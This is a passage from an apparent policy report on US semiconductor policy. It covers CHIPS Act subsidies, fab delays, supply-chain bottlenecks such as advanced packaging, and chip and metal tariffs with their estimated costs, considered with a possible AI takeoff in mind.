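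The act also allows loans, but only two companies took them, for a total of $5.5 billion. A loan saves a company only the difference in interest, so borrowing $5 billion at one percentage point below the market rate would save $50 million a year.

Any company that builds an eligible chip fab, or a plant that makes chipmaking equipment, can claim the tax credit without a contract with the Commerce Department. The credit covers a percentage of what the company spends on buildings and machinery integral to the plant. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*, the company can treat the credit as a tax payment, so it receives cash if the credit exceeds the tax it owes. The rate was originally 25%. Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that the 2025 budget law raised it to 35% for property that enters service after 2025.

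### What a fab costs before and after support

A hypothetical fab costs $20 billion, of which $18 billion qualifies for the credit (land, for example, does not). Its grant covers 12.8% of the total cost, the same share as Samsung's award in Texas. The table shows the result in billions of dollars, without accounting for any tax on the grant or the smaller depreciation deductions that come with the credit.

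| | No support | Grant and 25% credit | Grant and 35% credit | 35% credit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fab | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Grant | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Tax credit | 0 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Left for the company to pay | 20.0 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.7 |

With both kinds of support at today's rate, the government pays about 44% of the cost. The support is worth somewhat less than that to the company because the credit arrives only when the plant enters service. If the company receives the credit four years after it spends the money, and its capital costs 8% a year, the $6.3 billion credit is worth 6.3/1.08⁴, or about $4.6 billion, at the time of spending.

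The cost gap with Taiwan depends on how much of the money goes to the building rather than to equipment. According to an industry article that the Congressional Research Service cites, fab construction takes twice as long and costs twice as much in the US as in Taiwan. Equipment, which makes up most of a fab's cost, is about the same price everywhere. If the building accounts for $7 billion of the $20 billion, the same fab would cost about $16.5 billion in Taiwan. On these assumptions, US support more than covers the extra cost of construction. It does not reduce the higher cost of running the fab, which continues for as long as the fab operates.

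### The awards of 2024 and the renegotiations of 2025

By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in direct funding for 40 projects, in addition to loans. About 59% of the funding went to leading-edge logic chips (processors) and 20% to leading-edge memory. Four companies received 84% of the combined grants and loans.

| Company | Final award in 2024 | Change in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
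|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | up to $11.6 billion, including loans | raised its planned US investment to $165 billion | plan now $265 billion; one fab in production |
| Intel | up to $7.9 billion | government converted its funding into a 9.9% stake | still building in Ohio, with opening planned for 2030 |
| Micron | up to $6.2 billion | raised its planned investment; received another $275 million | started work in New York in January |
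| Samsung | up to $4.7 billion | none announced | grant still 12.8% of planned investment |

President Trump asked Congress in March 2025 to scrap the act, arguing that tariffs would be better at bringing fabs to the country. Congress kept it, and the administration turned to renegotiating the awards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that June that funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron met that standard by announcing larger investments, without giving up any money, and the government paid Micron more. The Congressional Research Service could not identify any award that the government had publicly cut or withdrawn by July 2026.

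A lower percentage is therefore weak evidence of a better deal. The percentage falls as soon as a company announces a bigger plan, years before it builds anything. The announced figures can also be unreliable. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, Trump said the company's investment had reached $365 billion. TSMC confirmed only $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026).

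In August 2025 the administration changed Intel's terms, agreeing to release $8.9 billion in return for shares. About $5.7 billion of this came from Intel's fab award, and the company no longer had to meet the award's milestones to receive it. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a Defense Department program for military chips, and remained subject to that program's conditions. The government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company owns less than 51% of its chip manufacturing business. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration could void the arrangement.

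Most smaller applicants have had to wait for final awards. In June 2026, twelve companies with preliminary terms had been waiting for more than a year. Their terms were worth about $1.6 billion in total, nearly half of it for the chipmaker Wolfspeed. The act's last year of funding, fiscal year 2026, ended on September 30.

### The deadline for starting construction

The 2025 budget law raised the tax credit but did not extend its deadline. A fab qualifies only if construction begins by December 31, 2026, and Congress had not changed that date by early December. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* had criticized an earlier Senate draft for also failing to extend the deadline.

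An extension has support in both parties. The Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, called for one in August. *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026) reports that Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on November 19 to extend the deadline by five years. Samsung and TSMC are building in those two states. The bill went to the Finance Committee, and the Semiconductor Industry Association urged Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

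The most likely way to extend the credit is through a large package of year-end legislation. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on December 3, Senate leaders were preparing to combine a temporary spending bill with the annual defense bill and other priorities. The extension was not guaranteed a place in that package.

Companies can meet the deadline by starting physical work or, according to the tax-software company Instead (2026), by incurring at least 5% of the project's cost, under a safe harbor rule. A fab that starts construction in December 2026 and opens in 2030 can therefore claim the full 35% credit, while an identical fab that starts in January 2027 gets nothing. TSMC broke ground on December 4, less than four weeks before the deadline, although strong demand for AI chips gave it ample reason to start regardless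 of the credit.

This deadline suits the industry poorly. SEMI (2026), a trade association, says companies need several years to find a site, get permits, arrange finance and build. A credit that Congress might let lapse does little for projects still being planned, and any large expansion in a takeoff would also begin at the planning stage.

### Why US fabs open late

Several of the largest projects have missed their original dates. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service.

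| Project | Planned start of production | Revised date | Main reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | 2025 | too few workers who could install equipment |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | 2028, later moved up to 2027 | uncertain subsidies, then stronger AI demand |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025, as announced in 2023 | slow federal funding |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | too little customer demand |
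| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | third quarter of 2030 | shortages of labor and supplies |
| Amkor packaging plant, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | a larger project on a new site |

Environmental review also delayed some projects. A 2024 law exempts certain CHIPS-funded projects from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of projects they approve or fund. Micron still needed a review because it planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands, which requires a federal permit that the exemption doesn't cover.

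A takeoff would remove some of these delays but not others. Intel slowed down because it lacked customers, which would hardly be a problem if AI companies were competing for every available chip. TSMC brought production at its second fab forward by about a year in response to growing AI orders. Shortages of electricians and lithography machines would probably get worse, because more chip orders would not by themselves increase the supply of either.

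### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 with a planned output of 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the first factory was increasing production of 4 nm chips and contributing to profits. The project took about five years to go from announcement to production.

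The second fab will take nearly as long. TSMC announced it in December 2022 and had finished the building by April 2025, but did not plan to start moving equipment in until the last quarter of 2026. Fitting out the cleanroom takes up some of that time, and TSMC executives have said they adjust the schedule to customer demand. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC said it expected the fab to begin volume production of 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027 (张 2026, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the call). It began volume production of 3 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022.

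The other fabs are further from production. Chen reports that equipment will start arriving at the third in September 2027 and that TSMC was preparing the fourth's site in July 2026. The fifth has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), but TSMC plans to bring A14, the generation after 2 nm, to the same campus. Cirrone (2026) reports in *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* that 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers are already on site.

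TSMC doesn't publish each fab's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The first Arizona fab's contribution to profits is indirect evidence that its yield is acceptable, because a fab that discarded much of its output would struggle to make money.

Costs are easier to estimate. TSMC told investors in October that its overseas fabs would reduce the company's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in the next few years as more US fabs start up. The reduction equals the overseas share of revenue multiplied by the difference in margin:

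reduction = s × (m_Taiwan − m_overseas)

If overseas fabs brought in 10% of revenue (s = 0.1), a 2-point reduction would mean their margin was 20 points lower than that of the Taiwanese fabs. With a company-wide margin of about 66%, a wafer that sold for $100 would cost about $32 to make in Taiwan and $52 overseas, or roughly 60% more. The 10% is an assumption, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The overseas figure also includes fabs outside the United States, and some start-up costs will fade. Customers bear part of the difference. TSMC sets its prices partly by where it makes a chip, as the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026) reports.

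AI companies can tolerate a markup of this size because the processor is only one part of an accelerator, and a laboratory short of compute would lose more by waiting than by paying the markup. In a takeoff, the years needed to build a fab are a more serious problem than the extra cost per wafer.

### From wafer to server

A fab does only part of the work of making an AI accelerator. It prints the processor's circuits on a wafer in hundreds of steps over several months, after which the wafer can be cut into separate chips. Meanwhile, a memory company stacks thin memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory. An advanced packaging plant then mounts the processor and several of these stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, so that data can move between them quickly. Another factory puts the finished accelerators into servers.

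| Step | Where most of it happens | In the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | leading companies, including Nvidia |
| Blank wafers | Asia | some production; GlobalWafers has an award of up to $406 million |
| Processor | Taiwan | 4 nm at TSMC Arizona, with 3 nm due in 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK hynix has broken ground in Indiana; Micron's New York fab is due in 2030 |
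| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Amkor's Arizona plant is due in 2028 |
| Server assembly | Asia and Mexico | some assembly, but many chips arrive inside finished equipment |

Packaging is the most awkward gap in US chip production. When TSMC began making processors for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in Arizona in 2025, it had to send the wafers to Taiwan for packaging, so an accelerator with an American-made processor can still depend on factories in Taiwan.

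A simple formula shows why a gap at one step matters so much. If a country can make P processors and M memory stacks a year, can package K accelerators, and each accelerator needs one processor and h stacks, its domestic output is:

N = min(P, M/h, K)

Suppose US plants could make one million processors and package 500,000 accelerators, but could make only two million memory stacks. If each accelerator needs eight stacks, the plants could complete only 250,000 accelerators. Doubling memory output would double that number, but doubling processor output would not change it. Without domestic packaging, the plants could not complete any accelerators, however many fabs the country had.

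The CHIPS awards do not match this arithmetic well. Amkor, the main packaging specialist among the recipients, received up to $407 million, or about 1% of the combined grants and loans. SK hynix received up to $958 million for its Indiana plant. These figures understate the total for packaging, because some of the money for larger companies also supports it. But processor fabs received most of the support.

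Chip packages are also getting larger. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the company was already mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and that he doubted any other company could do so. TSMC is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. A US packaging plant that opens in 2028 will be of limited use for the newest accelerators unless it can handle these larger sizes.

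### Lithography machines and materials

No American company makes the EUV lithography machines that every leading-edge fab needs, though their Dutch maker, ASML, produces the light sources in California. According to 张's transcript, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in October that equipment was in short supply and that the company was working with suppliers well in advance.

US subsidies can influence where ASML's next lithography machines go, but they add little to the number ASML can build. If TSMC installs a machine in Phoenix, it can't install that machine in Tainan. While the machines are scarce, moving fabs to the United States protects the country against a cut-off in chip supplies but does little to increase the world's compute. To speed up an intelligence explosion, or to let the United States keep up in one, policymakers would also have to help ASML and its suppliers expand,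 and most of those companies are outside US jurisdiction.

ASML's newer High-NA machines, which print finer patterns, are less urgent for TSMC. It plans to adopt them in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and affordable. Wei denied that adopting them later than its competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage.

Materials have received modest support. Hemlock Semiconductor, which makes purified silicon for wafer manufacturers, received up to $325 million. This and the GlobalWafers award make up about 2% of the grants and loans. The tax credit covers plants that make chipmaking equipment but not those that make upstream materials. Leddy reports that a bipartisan bill, the SEMI Investment Act, would add materials plants. Until Congress passes it, a company that makes specialty gases or chemicals for fabs has less reason to follow its customers to Arizona, and the fabs will keep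 importing those supplies.

### How much leading-edge output could move

ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) gave the then-standard forecast that the US share of capacity for advanced logic chips (below 10 nm) would rise from almost nothing in 2022 to 28% by 2032. That forecast is now out of date. TSMC has since added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, but it has also expanded in Taiwan, where it recently decided to build another 3 nm fab.

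TSMC's building plans are a better guide to the next few years. In October it planned 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The foreign plants, including at least one in Japan, would make up 28% to 32% of the total. This suggests that less than a third of TSMC's new leading-edge capacity will be in the United States, although plants differ in size and some will only package chips. TSMC is also considering sites in Texas and has discussed sharing capacity with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant.

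The US still has only about 12% of world production capacity for chips of all kinds, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*. CSIS expects US data centers to install more than $1.4 trillion of semiconductors by 2030, most of them imported. It warns that the new leading-edge fabs may not reach full capacity until the end of the decade.

Even 28% of world capacity would make a large difference in an emergency. If a war closed every foreign fab, a country with that share would need log2(1/0.28), or about 1.8, doublings to restore the previous world total, compared with 4.3 if it started from 5%. But if each doubling took as long as a US fab takes to build now, even 1.8 doublings could mean most of a decade with far fewer new leading-edge chips than before.

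### Would companies have built anyway?

Critics of the act doubt that it caused much of the building, because TSMC announced its Arizona project two years before the act passed and Samsung announced its Taylor fab in November 2021. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that chip companies had begun hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the act. This weakens the critics' argument about timing, because companies could respond to subsidies they expected before the act passed, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed away without the money.

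Several companies postponed their projects when subsidies were slow to arrive. The delays suggest that the money affected when companies built, though a company negotiating over an award also has an incentive to look hesitant.

The size of the grants is probably the best evidence that they are not why TSMC is expanding. TSMC expects capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide in 2026 alone, more than nine times the $6.6 billion in grants it can receive for Arizona over many years. With AI demand this strong and a gross margin of about 66%, it would almost certainly be expanding somewhere without them. The tax credit, however, is large enough to influence where it builds. If half of the $265 billion plan qualified, the credit would be worth about $46 billion.

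A subsidy for one purpose can also free up a company's money for another. Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* points out that the act bars companies from using CHIPS funds to buy back their own shares but lets them use other money to do so. Payment by milestone ensures that the promised fab exists, but the company might have built it without the subsidy.

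Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute wants Congress to let the credit expire, which he calls the easiest way to stop subsidizing data centers and the AI build-out (*CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, asked the White House in October 2025 to extend the credit to AI data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). Michel's case is reasonable if the aim is to save public money during a boom. But data centers are much easier to fill with imported chips in normal times than to supply during an embargo, so the security argument is stronger for subsidizing fabs than for subsidizing data centers.

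Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee add that subsidies reward well-connected companies and provoke other countries into subsidizing their own. Other countries were already doing so. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, notes that the third round of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has about $47.5 billion, more than the entire US manufacturing program. He wants the tax credit extended to 2032 and argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States, while the credit makes the investment affordable.

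### Does the stake in Intel distort decisions?

The shares give taxpayers a return if Intel recovers, which an ordinary grant does not. Intel's finance chief said the deal was also meant to deter the company from selling its manufacturing business. Intel is the only American company trying to make leading-edge processors for outside customers, so there is a security case for keeping that business intact.

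Under the original contract, Intel had to build before it received the money. The new agreement removed that condition from $5.7 billion, which weakens discipline on the company. The government has also become the largest shareholder in a company whose competitors it subsidizes, regulates and taxes. It could be tempted to steer orders to Intel, or to keep a struggling project alive to protect its investment. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service warn of inefficiency and favoritism.

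Intel needed customers as well as money. In July 2025 it said it might cancel the Ohio project if it couldn't find more of them. Nvidia agreed to work with Intel that September, and construction in Ohio was continuing in June 2026. If the project gives the United States another source of advanced processors, customers will have mattered at least as much as the government's shares.

### Is the newest process staying in Taiwan?

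TSMC started volume production of 2 nm chips in Taiwan in the last quarter of 2025, when its Arizona fab was making 4 nm chips. TSMC expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027 and to begin mass production of A14 in 2028. If Arizona gets each new generation several years after Taiwan, the United States will still depend on Taiwan for the most efficient chips, however many fabs it subsidizes.

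Older processes are still useful, though. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a version of 4 nm, and 3 nm was TSMC's largest source of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while 2 nm brought in only 8%. A takeoff that began in 2027 or 2028 would run mostly on chips of these older generations. Arizona could supply some of the processors, but many would have to cross the Pacific for packaging until Amkor or TSMC opened a suitable plant in the United States.

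## Tariffs on chips and metals

Trump preferred tariffs to the CHIPS Act's grants. A tariff is a tax that an importer pays, usually as a percentage of a good's value. It raises the price of foreign goods, which lets domestic producers with higher costs compete. A foreign company can avoid the tariff by building a plant inside the country. Unlike a subsidy, a tariff raises money for the government. But if the taxed good is an input to factories or data centers, the tariff also raises costs for the industries the government wants to expand.

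A TSMC wafer that sells for $100 might cost $32 to make in Taiwan or $52 in Arizona, in line with the rough estimate above for overseas fabs. Without a tariff, TSMC earns $68 on the Taiwanese wafer and $48 on the Arizona one. A 25% tariff adds $25 to the cost of importing the Taiwanese wafer. If TSMC absorbs the tariff, it earns $43 on that wafer, $5 less than on the Arizona one. If it instead raises its US price to $125, it earns $68 on the Taiwanese wafer and $73 on the Arizona one, the same $5 gap.

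A tariff of this size could therefore change where TSMC builds its next fab, but only if the company expects the tariff to last. CSIS estimates that US fabs take more than three years on average from permitting to first production. A fab that entered permitting in late 2026 would open after Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could cancel the tariff.

Buyers would pay more in the meantime. CSIS estimates that chips account for about 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centers. A $1 billion data center would therefore cost $135 million more if its builder imported all the chips and suppliers passed on the full 25% tariff. A company with a fixed budget could then build only 88% as much. It could also avoid the tariff by building in another country.

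### The January 2026 tariff on advanced chips

On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), is based on a Commerce Department finding that chip imports threaten national security. The department found that the United States consumes roughly a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. It also found that AI chip imports were a threat when they did not help build up the US technology supply chain.

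The tariff covers far less than that finding might suggest. It applies only to processors in one of two narrow technical ranges and to products containing them. The ranges are based on total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation's inputs, and on the speed at which the processor exchanges data with its memory.

| | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
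|---|---|---|
| First range | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second range | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 990 × 16, or 15,840. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it falls in the first range. AMD's MI325X falls in the second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators are too fast for either range, so the tariff does not cover them.

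Chips inside the ranges are also exempt if the importer intends them for any of these uses:

- US data centers that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new power for AI work.
- Repairs or replacements in the United States.
- Research and development in the United States.
- US startups, as defined by a category in securities law for companies below a revenue limit.
- Consumer electronics outside data centers, including gaming, personal computers and cars.
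- Civil industrial uses outside data centers, such as factory robots and machinery.
- The US public sector.

The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the domestic supply chain. These exemptions leave few American buyers subject to the tariff. A cloud company that filled a 50 MW data center with H200s might owe it, if the company was too large to count as a startup and no other exemption applied. The law firm White & Case notes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the initial instructions did not specify how importers should prove the intended use.

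### Why the tariff falls mainly on chips for China

White & Case concludes that the real target of the chip tariff is chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China and wanted the United States to receive 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider export licenses for the H200, the MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). One condition is testing of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States.

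Under the testing rule, chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan must pass through the United States for testing before they go to China under an export license. The seller pays the tariff when it brings them in, which comes to $7,500 on a chip worth $30,000. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules out such refunds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips when they arrive.

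This tariff gives TSMC almost no reason to build in Arizona, because most chips for American customers are exempt. It makes compute more expensive for Chinese developers, but a laboratory very short of chips would probably pay the extra 25%. The export rule matters more to the American lead. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that making more for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. If officials strictly enforced the capacity condition during a takeoff, when every advanced fab would probably be full, few exports would qualify.

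### The planned second phase

The January proclamation also describes a second phase, to follow trade negotiations. It would put "significant" tariffs on a much wider range of chips, on chipmaking equipment and on products that contain chips. An offset program would lower tariffs for companies that invest in US chip production or in some parts of its supply chain. The proclamation does not specify the tariff rate or how much relief companies would get for each dollar invested.

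CSIS estimates that about 80% of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other goods, such as servers from Mexico and Taiwan. A tariff on loose chips alone would therefore miss most imported chips. It would also penalize companies that assemble servers in the United States, since they would pay the tariff on imported chips while importers of finished servers would not.

A tariff on chipmaking equipment would work against the tax credit for fabs. If a $20 billion fab needed $8 billion of imported machines, a 25% tariff would add $2 billion to its cost, or about $1.3 billion after a 35% tax credit. Chipmakers would have no domestic supplier for EUV lithography machines.

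The proclamation required the Commerce Department to report by July 1, 2026, on the market for chips in US data centers, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The department had still not published the report in late August, according to Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Around the same time, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that officials might end the data-center exemption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on September 2 that companies producing in the United States would pay nothing and that others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

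Trump went further on December 4, after the groundbreaking at TSMC's Arizona site, threatening tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, on companies without US plants (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). But as of early December, the second phase had not begun, and the narrow January tariff and its exemptions were still in force.

The data-center exemption would matter much more in the second phase than it does now. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits it with letting in $143.2 billion of computer processing units almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. But much of that equipment would probably have escaped the tariff anyway because it fell outside the technical ranges. If Trump extended the tariff to all servers without an exemption, a 25% tariff on the same imports would come to almost $36 billion in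 six months.

### Taiwan's investment for tariff relief

The January 2026 agreement between the United States and Taiwan contains the clearest version of the offset idea. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that Taiwanese companies promised at least $250 billion of direct investment in US chip, energy and AI manufacturing. In return, a Taiwanese company building new chip capacity in the United States can import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity free of Section 232 tariffs during construction. Imports above that quota will face a reduced rate. When the plant is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times its US output.

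A company's import quota falls once its fab is complete, but its total tariff-free supply stays the same because the fab's output makes up the difference. Suppose a company plans a US fab that can process 20,000 wafers a month. During construction, it can import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month tariff-free. Afterwards, it can import 30,000 and make 20,000 in the United States, for the same total. To avoid the tariff on all its American sales, a company therefore needs US capacity equal to 1/2.5, or 40%, of those sales.

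This design avoids taxing the chips that customers need while a fab is under construction. But planned capacity earns as much relief as finished capacity, so a company that builds slowly loses no relief unless officials impose deadlines. According to Focus Taiwan, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said the memorandum set no date for completing the $250 billion of investment. CSIS suggests a stricter approach for data-center chips, which would exempt them for five years and then phase in tariffs as US fabs reach agreed levels of monthly production.

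The quotas also have little value until a broad chip tariff exists. In June, Taiwan was still negotiating the details and wanted them settled before the United States imposed the tariff. Cheng said the later the tariff came, the better, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). In September, Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce another $20 billion to $30 billion of investment, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

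### Steel, aluminum and copper

The metal tariffs are much broader than the chip tariffs and have been in place longer. In 2018 Trump put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum. In 2025 he raised both to 50% and extended them to many products made from these metals. A 50% tariff on copper took effect in August 2025, with refined copper exempt until a review in January 2027.

Steel, aluminum and copper go into almost everything a data center or fab needs apart from the chips. Steel supports the building, and copper carries electricity through cables, transformers and switchgear (equipment that controls and protects circuits). CSIS finds that the United States imports about 26% of its steel and half of its aluminum. Tariffs often raise the price of domestic metal too, because US producers can charge more when imports cost more.

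In April 2026 the administration revised the list of metal products covered by tariffs. It excluded accelerator boards and server racks. Large backup generators, switchgear and complete cooling systems are also not on the list. The tariffs still apply to structural steel, some cooling units, insulated wire and certain transformer parts. According to CSIS, equipment that makes up roughly 64% of a data center's cost is now outside the metal tariffs.

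These omissions help data-center builders but can hurt American equipment makers. If a US factory uses $200,000 of metal in a switchgear unit that sells for $1 million, and tariffs raise metal prices by 40%, the unit costs $80,000 more to make. A foreign factory pays the world price for metal and can ship the finished unit to the United States without paying the metal tariff. Other tariffs on the unit may cancel this advantage, depending on where it comes from. Without them, the policy protects steel mills at the expense of the companies that turn steel into grid equipment.

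The same problem affects transformers. Utilities wait years for large ones, so they may accept a somewhat higher price, but a tariff on imported parts raises costs for the US plants that would have to expand to shorten the wait. CSIS also finds that American-made cooling systems are typically 30% to 60% imported content.

The US would need far more steel and aluminum in an AI takeoff, and tariffs could help by encouraging companies to open mills beforehand. US steel output rose 3% in 2025 as tariffs went up, though the tariffs may not have caused all of the increase. The increase is also small compared with the elevenfold growth in the metals industry's share of output needed in Binder's model. New mills also need cheap electricity, construction workers and machinery, which tariffs don't provide.

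### The Supreme Court ruling and what replaced the emergency tariffs

Trump based his broadest tariffs of 2025 on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law for dealing with foreign threats. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorize tariffs. The decision ended the global "Liberation Day" tariffs but did not affect the metal and chip tariffs, which were imposed under Section 232.

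Trump first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs, to set a global tariff of 10%. The Court of International Trade ruled 2–1 against that tariff in May (Almazora, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, 2026). In July the administration replaced it with tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on goods from 60 trading partners, which it accused of failings over forced labor. It imposed these under Section 301 of the same act, which allows action against unfair foreign trade practices. Some Taiwanese goods face the 10% rate (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty*, 2026).

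On November 25 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed further Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies for having too much manufacturing capacity. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), the maximum would be 20% for most Chinese goods and 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union. Lee gives a figure of up to 25% for South Korea. The deadline to request a hearing is January 5, 2027.

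| Goods | Legal basis | Rate | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the H200 and MI325X ranges | Section 232 | 25% | in force, with broad exemptions |
| Other chips, chipmaking equipment and products containing chips | Section 232 | undecided | planned second phase |
| Steel and aluminum | Section 232 | 50% | in force |
| Copper | Section 232 | 50% | in force; refined copper exempt |
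| Certain goods from 60 economies | Section 301, forced labor | 10% or 12.5% | in force |
| Certain goods from 14 economies | Section 301, excess capacity | varies by country | proposed |

The excess-capacity argument fits AI hardware badly because memory for AI is scarce. According to Lee, USTR's case against South Korea cites the country's share of more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the type of chip stacked to make high-bandwidth memory. A tariff might persuade Samsung and SK hynix to build some future plants in the United States, but for several years it would mostly raise the price of memory that American data centers are short of.

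### Estimates of the cost

Most published estimates concern a broad chip tariff that the United States has not imposed. They measure different things, so their totals are not directly comparable.

| Estimate | Tariff assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2025 | policies then in force or proposed | $75 billion to $100 billion of extra AI infrastructure costs over five years |
| CSIS, 2026 | 100% on all chips and products containing them | $1.44 trillion added to $2.7 trillion of data-center investment by 2030 |
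| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), June 2026 | 25% on data-center chips | $90 billion a year in lost investment and output |
| CCIA, October 2026 | 25% on chips and servers | $180 billion a year in lost investment and output |
| ITIF, 2025 | 25% on chips | $1.4 trillion of lost GDP over ten years |
| ITIF, 2026 | 25% on chips | $1.6 trillion of lost GDP over ten years |

The first CSIS estimate comes from *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*. For the later one, CSIS multiplies the value of data-center chips by the tariff. The $1.44 trillion figure equals the value of all the chips, which assumes that all of them are imported. CSIS also says that the United States imports about 60% of the chips it uses, which would reduce the figure to about $860 billion. The share for AI chips is probably higher than the national average, so the actual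 figure may be between the two. At a 25% rate, the range would be $216 billion to $360 billion.

CSIS also considers a 100% tariff that exempts every company that operates in the United States or has promised to. The added cost would be minimal because nearly all the big suppliers and buyers would qualify. But such a broad exemption would give those companies little reason to invest more than they had already promised.

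CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, calculates in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) that a 25% tariff would raise construction costs by 15.6%, which implies that about 62% of the cost is subject to the tariff. It assumes that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about 20% of planned construction. In CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), the estimated annual loss doubles, mainly because companies had raised their investment plans. CCIA, which also funded the CSIS brief, wants to keep the exemption and extend it to smaller data centers.

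The 20% assumption matters most and is hard to check. AI companies kept increasing their spending as servers became more expensive, so they might cancel few projects over a 15.6% rise, though they could move some abroad. CCIA also overstates the effect on GDP by treating lost investment as lost output. Much of that investment goes to imported chips, and imports do not count toward US GDP.

In ITIF's model of the whole economy, expensive chips lead companies to buy less computing equipment, which makes workers less productive. ITIF (2025) estimated that the government would collect $21 billion in chip tariffs over ten years and lose nearly $186 billion in other taxes. Long and Ostertag (2026), in *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, put the loss of GDP at $170 per person in the first year and a cumulative $4,825 by the tenth. Both estimates assume that a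 broad tariff lasts for a decade, which is far from certain.

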